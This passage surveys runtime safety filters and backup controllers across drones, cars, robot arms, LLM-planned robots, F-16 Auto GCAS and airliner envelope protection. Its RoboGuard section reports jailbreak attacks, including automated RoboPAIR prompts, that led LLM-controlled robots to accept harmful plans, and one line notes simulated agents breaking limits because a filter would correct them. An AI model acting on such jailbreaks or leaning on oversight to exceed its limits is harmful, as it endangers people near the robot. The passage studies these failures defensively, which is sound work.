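The small drone tested before the F-16 Guardrails flights was a racing quadrotor with a human pilot as the primary controller. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) used the backup-set method to confine it to a box of airspace. The backup controller slowed the drone to a hover and, if a wall was close, moved it a little way back inside. Without that move, the pilot could have been trapped at the boundary, where the backup has full control. An earlier version of the filter tended to get stuck there when its model was inaccurate.

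The blending rule also needed a change for racing speeds. A filter tuned to brake smoothly at 100 kilometres an hour would interfere with a slow drone long before it came near a wall. Singletary and colleagues therefore divided the margin by the speed towards the wall, v⊥, so that the backup's share of the command became

$$\lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)/v_\perp}$$

A slow drone can fly close to the wall under almost full pilot control, while a fast one starts braking much earlier. A 10-gram microcontroller on the drone ran the whole filter 400 times a second.

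In the main flight test, the pilot flew the drone at 104 kilometres an hour toward a virtual wall 40 metres from the starting point. The drone began to brake 15 metres from the wall, tilted almost 90 degrees, and stopped 1.7 metres short while the pilot kept pushing, an average deceleration of about 3 g. In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres to mimic a radio failure. The drone fell at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and the filter stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground. The simulated fall was faster because the simulation left out air resistance. In each of four further flights, the drone approached a boundary two to four times and never left the box. The pilot had no task to complete, so the tests don't measure how much the filter reduces task success, but the blending rule does slow a drone that flies along a wall.

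A geofence suits this method unusually well because its walls don't move, the drone can get its position from satellite navigation instead of from images, and a quadrotor can hover almost anywhere.

### Cars in traffic and on a race track

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, built a filter called Simplex-Drive for a car that changes lanes in dense traffic. The primary controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The backup uses velocity obstacles, which are the velocities that would cause a collision within a set time limit. If a lorry 30 metres ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second and the limit is eight seconds, the backup rules out 25 metres per second, because the car would reach the lorry in six seconds. It allows 23 metres per second, at which the car would take ten. In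 its basic form, the calculation assumes that other vehicles keep their present velocities, but drivers often change speed or direction.

Chen and colleagues proved the design correct and tested it in simulation. They report that the car always stayed safe, even when the network steered towards unsafe states, and that the filter did not reduce performance. This is an early result with a learned primary controller, and it applies to real roads only if the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

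A safe envelope can also be too small because the proof is too conservative, even if the backup is good. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that enlarges the envelope while the system runs. When the primary controller proposes a command that would leave the known envelope, the program tries to prove that the backup would be safe from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the program adds that state, and all the states the backup would pass through, to the envelope. If the proof fails, the program tries to repair the backup by finding a short sequence of commands that leads back to the envelope, proving the sequence safe, and adding it to the backup as a patch. The backup takes over only if both attempts fail.

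In their small example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, but the initial proof covers only −1 to 2. When the primary controller would take x to 4, the program finds that the existing backup can still keep x within the limits. At 6, the backup would let x rise past 8, so the program adds a patch that reverses direction for two cycles. A second repair extends the envelope to the upper limit of 8.

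The main tests used simulated laps of the Spielberg and Silverstone race tracks. The primary controller was a conventional path follower, but the method treats it as a black box and would also accept a neural network. The backup steered to the centre of the road and stopped. The car had to stay on the track and leave the strip along either edge within two time units of touching it. In one series of 15,000 control cycles, about seven and a half laps, the program enlarged the envelope 2,945 times and the backup took over 123 times. When the program tried to prove larger blocks of states safe at once, it made only 803 enlargements, but more proofs failed and the backup took over 268 times. The number of proofs fell after the first lap as the envelope came to cover the primary's usual path. Maderbacher and colleagues measured how often the backup intervened but not lap times, so the gain in speed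 is unknown.

An ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds, but a proof could take most of a second, during which a racing car travels tens of metres. Ten laps with repairs took 4 hours of computing for the Spielberg track and 18 for Silverstone. Developers would therefore do the repairs in a simulator before the car drives. The model lets the car change speed instantly, so stopping is a far better backup there than on a real track, where braking distance makes up most of the envelope.

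An evaluator would also be approving a different kind of system, because the envelope and the backup change over ten laps, depending on where the primary controller goes. Only the rule that nothing enters the envelope without a proof stays fixed.

### Commands that are safe but ruin the mission

A vehicle can stay within every driving limit and still fail its mission, as when a delivery van skips its stops. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extend the monitor to cover such failures. Their simulated car must pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach a goal within its fuel budget. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would come too close to a collision or could no longer complete the mission. The backup controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

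Tsai and Hariri used a rule-based planner as the primary controller and inserted faults into it, such as commands to bypass a checkpoint. They ran 108 simulations with each method. Without a filter, the car completed 44% of its missions. It also completed 44% with a Simplex filter adapted from Simplex-Drive, which checked only driving safety and detected none of the mission faults. The mission-level filter raised the success rate to 73% and cut the share of runs that entered a restricted zone from 31% to 15%. In a smaller test, a network trained for highway driving issued the commands. It completed 28% of 36 missions alone, 25% with the driving-safety filter and 75% with the mission-level filter.

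The filter raised task success because faults had been deliberately inserted into the planner, so the result does not show an exception to the usual trade-off between safety and task success. On runs without inserted faults, the filter rejected 8% of feasible commands with a four-step lookahead.

Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed runs. The backup had taken over in all of them, and 24 involved a failure of driving safety. One weakness is that the monitor tests what would happen if the car kept following the proposed command. It does not simulate the backup, so a command can pass even if the backup could not keep the car safe afterwards. The system therefore lacks the kind of envelope that the proofs require.

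A better monitor would not solve the harder problem of designing a backup that can guarantee the mission. The backup can often avoid a collision just by stopping, but a stopped car never reaches its checkpoint. To guarantee the mission, the backup must be able to complete it, so it has to do much of the primary controller's job and still be simple enough to verify.

### Robot arms run by general-purpose models

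A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Such a model can do many tasks, but the instruction contains no requirement to leave other objects alone. The limits therefore have to come from the scene in front of the robot, and engineers cannot write them in advance.

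*VLSA* (2025) introduced AEGIS, a filter that keeps a robot's hand from hitting an obstacle without retraining the vision-language-action (VLA) model that controls the robot. At the start of a task, software identifies the object to avoid, finds it in the camera images and encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter then uses a control barrier function to make the smallest change to each command that keeps the hand away from the ellipsoid. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the protection to the wrist and forearm, which can knock over a glass while the hand reaches past it, and tracks the object as it moves.

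Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulations used six patterns of motion, one of them stationary, with 624 runs of each. The primary controller was π0.5, a publicly released vision-language-action model. A run counted as a collision if anything disturbed the object by more than a millimetre. The published averages break down as follows:

| Outcome | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, object undisturbed | 29.4% | 50.4% |
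| Task completed, object disturbed | 33.6% | 11.0% |
| Task not completed, object undisturbed | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| Task not completed, object disturbed | 32.0% | 16.3% |

The total share of completed tasks hardly changed, at 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it. But with the filter, the robot much more often avoided the object and then failed to finish the task. One likely reason is that the model issues ten commands at a time and can't respond to the filter's corrections until it plans the next ten.

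In a test with a real tabletop arm, a person carried a bottle or box across the arm's path. The arm touched the object in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. It completed the task 13 times without the filter and 11 times with it. Even with so few runs, the difference in contacts is large enough to take seriously, but the difference in completed tasks could easily be chance.

A collision rate of 27% in simulation is still far from bounded behaviour. Some of the remaining collisions come from errors in locating the object, but in the motion pattern that was hardest to track, the filter failed in 18% of runs even when given the object's exact shape and position. The filter does not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the forearm will move. More seriously, if no command satisfies all the constraints, the software carries out the model's original command,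 whereas a Simplex filter would switch to its backup. Agarwal and Raghunathan treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result and claim no guarantee for the moving object.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. Its filter solves an equation over the free space around the robot to get a smooth margin that falls to zero at the surface of every obstacle. In simulation, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. The team has also run it on a real Franka arm among moving obstacles and people who interfered. The simulated tests used the same family of scenes as Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary objects, in which their filter avoided collisions in 73% of runs. The unfiltered model also did worse in those tests, at 16.6%, so different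 test conditions may explain part of the gap between the filters.

The design in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes the missing backup. A model proposes 8 or 16 short movement sequences, a learned predictor ranks them by progress and risk, and a fixed geometric test removes those that break a limit. The predictor can reorder the permitted sequences but can't readmit a rejected one. If none is left, the robot stops. If that fails, it tries to retrace its steps, then to plan again, and finally calls for a human operator. In 600 simulated runs, adding the predictor raised task success by 7 percentage points over the geometric test alone. The predictor still missed 14% of collisions, which is a good reason not to use it to decide which sequences are permitted. The guarantee doesn't cover blind spots in the sensors, loads that the robot's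 model leaves out, or obstacles that bend, all of which are common in kitchens.

### When the filter and the policy share a camera

Suppose the model and the filter each miss a glass in 5% of scenes. If these errors are independent, both miss the glass in 0.25% of scenes. If both fail in exactly the same scenes, perhaps because of glare, the figure is 5%, and the filter catches none of the model's misses. A designer who measures each error rate separately can't tell which case applies.

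Many of the new filters depend on the same images as the model. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's test on the real arm, one camera unit supplied images to both the model and the filter. The filter also received depth measurements from that unit, and the model received images from a second camera on the wrist. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) also depends on the model itself. It uses the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence its output, to identify the object the robot is meant to touch, then removes that object from its list of obstacles. Otherwise, the filter would treat every object as an obstacle and never let the robot pick anything up. But if the model misidentifies a wine glass as the cup the robot was told to fetch, the filter may stop protecting the glass just as the robot reaches for it.

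*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict the results of their actions, lists shared failure as a general hazard. A learned evaluator and the policy it judges can fail together if they share training data or an internal representation.

Agarwal and Raghunathan's experiments give some idea of how much protection the filter loses by working from images. In their hardest tracking condition, the unfiltered model collided in 46.0% of runs. The filter reduced this to 18.4% with exact information about the object, 22.4% with camera-based detection and tracking, and 30.3% when it located the object once and never updated the position. The filter kept most of its benefit when working from images, but the simulated cameras had clean lenses and perfect depth measurements.

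In six of those 624 runs, the software that names the hazard produced the same plausible but wrong phrase, so the filter guarded another object. The robot could then hit the glass even if every later calculation was correct. The average collision rate did not reveal the problem.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares learned filters that receive the true positions of objects with filters that work from images and a written rule. Each filter was tested on the same 50 scenes per task. Both kinds reduced collisions, but with the image-based filters the robot completed fewer tasks and still had high collision rates when grabbing or wiping. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a camera-only filter for a moving robot to imitate one that had fuller information about its surroundings. This training may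 teach the filter to use the image better, but the theorem about the lorry in fog still applies.

A separate sensor is the more direct remedy. A laser scanner can detect a glass door that a camera misses, or the other way round. A force sensor in the wrist can at least stop the arm after a light touch.

### "Do not spill"

For a robot carrying coffee, distance is the wrong quantity to limit. When a cup accelerates sideways, the surface of the liquid tilts. In a cup of radius R whose liquid stands a height c below the rim, the liquid reaches the rim at a steady acceleration of

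$$a = \frac{g\,c}{R}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a radius of 4 centimetres and 1 centimetre to spare, the limit is about 2.5 metres per second squared. A sudden start can make the liquid slosh roughly twice as high, which halves the limit.

An engineer can write a formula for spilling, at least for a simple cup held upright, but it depends on how full the cup is, and a camera beside an opaque mug can't measure that. If the engineer allows for a cup full to the brim, c is zero and the robot may not accelerate at all. If the engineer assumes there is a centimetre of space below the rim, the guarantee fails for fuller cups.

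The backup also changes, because stopping as hard as possible to avoid an obstacle can spill the coffee. An arm moving at 1 metre per second can stop in 5 centimetres if it brakes at 10 metres per second squared, but it needs 20 centimetres if braking is limited to 2.5. The filter therefore has to intervene earlier to avoid the obstacle without spilling. In some states it can't do both, so someone has to decide in advance whether the robot should spill the coffee or hit the glass.

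Rules about time and order are easier to state precisely. In one of Maderbacher and colleagues' tests, a controller had to refill a water tank within 30 time units of its level falling below a threshold. The filter enforces such a rule by adding a clock to the system's state and treating a missed deadline as a forbidden state, so the ordinary proof of invariance applies. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* includes rules about the order in which a robot must act. A filter could track these in a similar way if it can recognize each completed step.

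When nobody can express a limit as a formula, such as keeping coffee in a cup, developers can train a network on examples of success and failure. The boundary of the constraint set is then a statistical estimate. A proof could still show that the robot stays inside the learned boundary, but only further tests could show whether the coffee stays in the cup there. People also have to agree on which examples are failures, including whether a single drop counts as a spill. The definition of a collision also affects results. When Agarwal and Raghunathan counted only runs in which the simulator recorded contact between the robot and the object, the filtered collision rate fell from 27% to 13%.

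### RoboGuard

Some robots use a large language model to turn a request into a plan, with steps such as "go to the loading bay" and "inspect the shelf". The rules these robots must follow may be as broad as "do not harm anyone". *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which translates such rules into precise ones for the robot's current surroundings.

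A separate language model receives the rules, a description of the robot, and a map of the places and objects found so far. It never receives the user's request, so a malicious user can't manipulate it directly. It reasons through each rule and writes formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never go to region 4". A conventional program then checks the proposed plan against the formulas. The robot carries out the plan if it passes and otherwise follows the safety formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed.

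The RoboGuard tests used seven kinds of harmful request, including finding the worst place to detonate a bomb, blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. Each kind had ten wordings, and each wording was run in three simulated environments, for a total of 210 trials per attack. Several attacks used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a language model's safety training. The program RoboPAIR generates these prompts automatically. The table shows how often the robot accepted an unsafe plan.

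| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jailbreak from a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, aimed at the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's internal state | not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot completed all ten safe tasks with and without the guard. This is a much better tradeoff between safety and performance than the arm filters achieved, partly because the guard evaluates whole plans, and plans for harmless errands rarely resemble attacks. However, with only ten tasks tested, the guard could still intervene needlessly in up to about a quarter of safe requests.

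Since the plan always satisfies the formulas, the remaining failures came from formulas that were missing or wrong. In some trials, the guard had to recognize that a hammer could serve as a weapon. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the guard's language model from reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random. So even an evaluator who had fully verified the checking program would still have to test the language model that writes the formulas. The planner and the guard both used GPT-4o, released in 2024. Newer models probably write better formulas, but attackers can use newer models too.

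The team also ran the system on a real four-wheeled Jackal robot. With RoboPAIR, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without the guard and none succeeded with it. At 95% confidence, the guard's failure rate for requests like these is therefore below about 8%. In one trial, the robot was asked to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so the guard wrote no rule and the robot set off to explore. Once the mapping software had found a person, the guard wrote a rule against approaching them and blocked the rest of the plan. The guard would not have protected a person whom the mapping software missed in this way.

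## Automatic overrides in daily service

Many US Air Force F-16s carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a safety filter that briefly takes control from the pilot to stop the aircraft from hitting the ground. It entered service in 2014, so there are years of experience with it outside tests. That experience is only indirect evidence about learned controllers, because the primary controller is a person. However, pilots can switch the system off, so whether they leave it on reflects their judgment of it.

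Auto GCAS addresses controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high g-forces. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to these accidents and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them.

### Predicting the path and pulling up

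*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the sequence. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map. The software predicts the aircraft's path over the map, models the recovery manoeuvre, and compares that manoeuvre with the terrain nearby. It does not intervene until the time left to avoid the terrain has almost run out. An autopilot then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and hands control back as soon as the aircraft has avoided the terrain.

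A fighter can rely on this one manoeuvre because it has the power to climb steeply. Transport and light aircraft climb less well but can turn quickly at their lower speeds. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* therefore describes an open-source version that gives them at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The monitor has to choose among them, so the takeover is a little less predictable than in a fighter.

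The designers also had to decide how late the system should intervene. Earlier projects had judged this by height above the ground, but in 1997 the American team and Swedish partners tried measuring it in time. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that a single rule approximated the results: pilots regard a recovery as needless if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

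A rough calculation shows why time works better than height. Take an aircraft diving at 200 metres per second, and suppose that about 4 of the 5 g go into bending its path upwards. If we ignore the time it needs to roll and build up g, the height it loses in the pull-up is

$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{4g}\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the dive angle.

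| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 seconds before it |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m | 52 m |
| 30° | 137 m | 150 m |
| 60° | 510 m | 260 m |

A system that always took over at 510 metres would barely save the aircraft in the 60-degree dive. In the 10-degree dive, it would take over about 14 seconds earlier than necessary, which any pilot flying low on purpose would find intolerable.

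The 1.5 seconds are also the designers' allowance for error. The combined errors in the terrain map, the position sensors and the model of the recovery must stay within that allowance, which is 150 metres of height in the 30-degree dive. If they could exceed it, the system would have to start some recoveries early enough to interfere with the pilot or too late to avoid the ground.

### Why rescue ranks third

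The designers ranked the system's requirements as first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the mission, and last to prevent collisions. For example, the system switches itself off if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude, because a pull-up based on a wrong estimate could fly the aircraft into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project uses the same ranking and states the general rule that a system should do nothing unless it can confirm both that there is danger and that it is helping.

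The filters in the safety proofs instead intervene sooner when they are less certain about the state, because their envelope shrinks. Auto GCAS also pulls up slightly earlier to cover small errors, but it does not intervene after a serious loss of information. Pilots therefore get very few needless interventions, but no guarantee that the aircraft will stay above the ground. A 2% miss rate means one failure in 50 emergencies, whereas the earlier calculation allowed a filter only one in 100,000. Auto GCAS is still a large improvement for a pilot who would otherwise have no backup.

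Convenience ranks above survival because a system saves nobody while it is off. Suppose a more sensitive version could prevent every collision while on, but its false alarms led pilots to switch it off on one flight in ten. If collisions were equally likely on every flight, it would prevent 90% of them, compared with 98% for the less sensitive version if pilots left it on.

Real emergencies are also so rare that false alarms can far outnumber them, even at a low rate. If 600 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year, and the system intervened needlessly once in every 1,000 hours, pilots would experience 120 needless interventions a year and perhaps one or two rescues. Most pilots would only ever experience the needless interventions.

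The Air Force had already seen this problem with warning systems, which tell the pilot to pull up but don't fly the aircraft. Niedober and colleagues note that nuisance warnings led pilots to turn the systems off. A warning also can't help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. A Defense Department study in 2005–06 found that the rate of these accidents had not changed even though many warning systems had been added. It concluded that fighters could meet the department's target of cutting accidents by 50% only with automatic recovery.

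### How pilots came to trust it

Researchers from the Air Force, NASA and California State University studied people involved with Auto GCAS for several years. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, then interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes. They asked what the pilots had first thought of the system, how their opinions had changed and why.

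Avoiding false alarms did the most to win the pilots' acceptance. They told the researchers that the last thing they wanted in combat was interference from an automatic system, and they became much more accepting once the 1.5-second rule had dealt with that worry. They also trusted the system because they had watched it work in tests, and the familiar recovery manoeuvre helped too.

The fourth influence was a pair of arrows, called chevrons, on the pilot's head-up display. They move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of takeover and meet when the system is about to act. Pilots could already predict what the override would do because the manoeuvre was fixed, and the chevrons let them anticipate when it would happen. A person supervising a learned controller could have a similar display, although a network can change its output faster than a person can read the display.

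Lyons and colleagues also saw a danger that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than before, or treat the whole system as a combat tool that makes risky flying safe. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they always had. Pilots who adapted in this way would resemble the simulated docking agents that broke their speed limits because a filter was there to correct them, except that the pilots would be doing it knowingly.

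The engineers' attitude was similar to the test pilots'. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12. The engineers described a "healthy skepticism" that gave way only as data accumulated. On a standard ten-level scale of automation, 80% of the engineers and 65% of the test pilots chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. When the engineers guessed the pilots' answer, 46% were correct. The researchers take this as a sign that the engineers understood their users, but that seems generous because more than half guessed wrong.

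Test pilots are an unusual group, and squadron pilots who receive the finished software have much less information for judging it. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes plans for a wider study that would include visits to six bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and to several Air National Guard bases. National Academies slides from 2021 report a sample of about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018.

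*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found in its first year of interviews that pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree. Reliable performance and news of lives saved raised their trust. The researchers were surprised that pilots said an activation did not hurt reputations, which removes one motive for switching the system off. They were also surprised that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations, a concern raised in the test-pilot study.

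Pilots also tended to blame the hardware when the system went wrong, so they kept their confidence in the design. That is reasonable if a sensor has failed, but if the software was at fault, blaming the hardware would hide a problem that every aircraft in the fleet shares.

Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analysed survey answers from 142 operational F-16 pilots, collected shortly after Auto GCAS entered service. The model relates people's use of a technology to how useful and how easy to use they find it, and a version adapted to Auto GCAS fitted the answers. Only about 12% of the pilots had experienced an activation by then. The rest were judging the system from training and other people's accounts, so their trust depended partly on which accounts they had heard.

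### Counting rescues

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Its undated statement mentions the system's move to the F-35 in 2019, so the count is from that year or later and may have risen since. An earlier count, in the laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighter units, had reported three confirmed rescues by 2016 and a fourth that May, when more than 600 F-16s carried the software.

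The FAA VAIL Project states that no F-16 has flown into terrain in this way in the more than eight years since the system was installed, which dates the statement to late 2022 or later. It gives no supporting accident data. The claim can apply only to aircraft that have the system, and according to Air Combat Command, some fighters lack the compatible digital flight computer that the software needs. The claim also excludes engine failures, mid-air collisions and all other accidents that Auto GCAS is not designed to prevent.

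Even if the claim is correct, eleven rescues are a small sample. A system that works 98% of the time would be expected to produce eleven rescues and no failures, but one that worked only 76% of the time would still have one chance in 20 of doing so. Air Combat Command counts 103 test flights before service, with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If those had been random trials, we could be 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than one in about 550 pull-ups.

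The test pilots were awake, expected the pull-up and had steered at the ground on purpose. Emergencies in service are unplanned, so 11 real ones may be better evidence than many staged ones. Daily use can also show things that a test can't, such as whether pilots leave the system on after the novelty has gone, whether they start flying lower, and how ageing sensors affect it. The chevrons are an example, because a scripted test flight would probably not reveal that pilots had changed their habits.

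Someone also has to decide what counts as a rescue. The system acts within about a second and a half of the last possible moment, when an alert pilot might still have pulled up but an unconscious one would not have. Air Force Reserve Command describes a rescued pilot's visit to Edwards, where the test squadron's commander said the system could have saved a pilot and a photographer who died in 2001 when their F-16, which lacked it, hit the ground. He is very likely right, but every entry in the count depends on a similar judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

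The survey suggests that a count of rescues can omit many activations. About 17 of the 142 pilots (12 per cent) reported one, whereas the Air Force had confirmed only four rescues in the whole fleet by May 2016. The other activations may have been deliberate demonstrations, needless interventions or unconfirmed rescues, and an evaluator would draw quite different conclusions from each. To tell which they were, the evaluator would need the number of pull-ups of each kind, the hours flown and the hours flown with the system off.

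Accident rates are much harder to cherry-pick than individual saves. The FAA VAIL Project states that warning systems have "certainly saved many lives", and their makers could no doubt list many examples, yet the fighter accident rate had not changed. Both can be true if pilots who had warnings took more risks, or if missions became more dangerous over the same period. For Auto GCAS, the useful comparison would be collisions per flight hour before and after installation, alongside the rate for similar fighters that never received it.

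### A learned optimizer in charge of cooling

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google and its AI company DeepMind made a learned optimizer, built from neural networks, the primary controller of cooling equipment in several Google data centres. An earlier system, from 2016, only made recommendations, which human operators carried out. The operators found this too much work and asked whether the software could act by itself.

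Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Its networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and it looked for the combination that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It discarded low-confidence actions, then checked the chosen action against a list of limits the operators had written. The data centre's local control system checked the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

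The backup consisted of the conventional rules and heuristics already used to run such plants. Operators could return to it at any time, and the software switched gradually to avoid jolting the equipment. A separate monitor checked for constraint violations and moved the plant to a neutral state if one occurred.

That last safeguard acts after a breach, while an envelope is supposed to prevent one. Gamble and Gao describe checks on commands and limits, but no proof that the plant could always recover from the state it was in. This might be good enough for a cooling plant if its limits leave some room before the servers overheat. It would be useless for an aircraft, because crossing the limit would mean hitting the ground.

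Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30% after a few months, up from 12% at launch. These savings are in the energy needed for each unit of cooling, compared with the plant's performance before AI control, not in the data centres' total electricity use. They attribute the improvement to more training data, but their graph plots a twelve-month average over less than a year, so some of the rise may come from older, weaker months dropping out of the average.

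The operators wrote the list of safety limits, but the developers kept the optimizer to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability. The developers acknowledged that this reduced the savings and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao don't say how large the reduction was.

They also don't report how often the local system rejected an action, how often the plant fell back on its old rules, or whether it ever broke a limit. Their 30% figure therefore measures performance, and an evaluator would have to rely largely on their word that the system is safe.

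The operators' reaction is still informative, because they had once carried out every action by hand and willingly gave that up for an optimizer that did some things they hadn't foreseen. They had already learned from its predecessor to spread the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer. In winter, the new system saved energy by making the water colder than normal, which one operator called "amazing". The operators had worked with the predecessor's recommendations first, had written many of the limits, and could take back control at any time. They also worked for the company that built the system, and a mistake would probably have cost Google money but not killed anyone.

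## Accidents that show what an envelope leaves out

A safety filter can do exactly what its designers specified and still hurt people if the specification missed something. Investigators have documented such cases in airliners and self-driving cars. Their reports show how filters fail under conditions that no tester thought to create. They can't show how often filters fail, because they leave out uneventful trips.

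Many airliners have flight envelope protection, which is similar to the safety filter. On an Airbus, the flight control computers monitor the angle of attack. If it nears the angle at which the wing stalls, they lower the nose, and the pilot can't override them by pulling back on the stick. This usually helps. When an Airbus A320 lost both engines and came down on the Hudson River in 2009, the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall.

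### A correct rule and a wrong measurement

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief wrong values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The two dives injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

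The Australian Transport Safety Bureau took three years to explain the accident. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the computers normally averaged the angles of attack from units 1 and 2. If one of these strayed from the other readings, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted whatever came next. This dealt with single spikes, sudden jumps and steady drifts. It failed if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. In the simulation that reproduced the first dive, the faulty unit gave 50.6° and the healthy one 2.3°, so the computers used

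$$\frac{50.6^\circ + 2.3^\circ}{2} \approx 26^\circ$$

Lowering the nose is the right response to an angle of attack of 26°, but the aircraft's actual angle was about 2°. The median of the three readings would have stayed near the true value. Airbus used medians for most other quantities but used an average for angle of attack because of how air flows past the three sensors.

Flight tests before certification had exposed a problem with the first version of the algorithm, and the redesign to fix it introduced the new fault. The safety assessment listed the general danger, that a false high reading could push the nose down, but not this way it could happen. As the ATSB explains, engineers mostly check a design against failures they already know about, and neither manufacturer had seen a unit produce repeated spikes. A requirement to withstand repeated spikes would probably have helped, but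 engineers were unlikely to write one before they had thought of the problem.

The accident was within the certification target. Investigators classed its effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and European guidance allowed a hazardous failure up to once in ten million flight hours. This was the only such event in 28 million hours. But a single event is thin evidence that the target was met, because it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one in six million hours.

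Six years later, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board had the opposite problem, when two sensors gave matching but wrong readings. The German investigators' account, the BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), includes an analysis by Airbus. As the aircraft climbed through 19,500 feet at −35°C, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in place. Their readings stayed at about 4.5° for an hour and a half.

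The frozen reading did no harm at first. But the angle at which the protection acts falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and it had fallen to 4.2° by Mach 0.675. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot near 31,000 feet, the computers lowered the nose. He pulled the stick as much as three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over and levelled off at 27,000 feet, but the crew had to keep pulling back on the stick for nearly an hour.

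The computers rejected the remaining sensor, which was working, because its readings differed from those of the other two. Technicians on the ground worked out the problem from transmitted data and suggested by text message which units to switch off. When the crew switched off one of them, the computers dropped into a mode without the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again. Nobody was hurt. Airbus later warned pilots that in this situation even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from going down.

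Blocked sensors can also keep the protection from acting when it should. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an A320 that stalled and crashed off Perpignan in November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The crew were doing low-speed checks and didn't know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors.

### An override with too much authority

MCAS, the system behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was meant to adjust how the controls felt, according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). It was not envelope protection, although the crashes are often grouped with accidents involving such protection. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward, which made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the regulations allow. MCAS restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose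 down.

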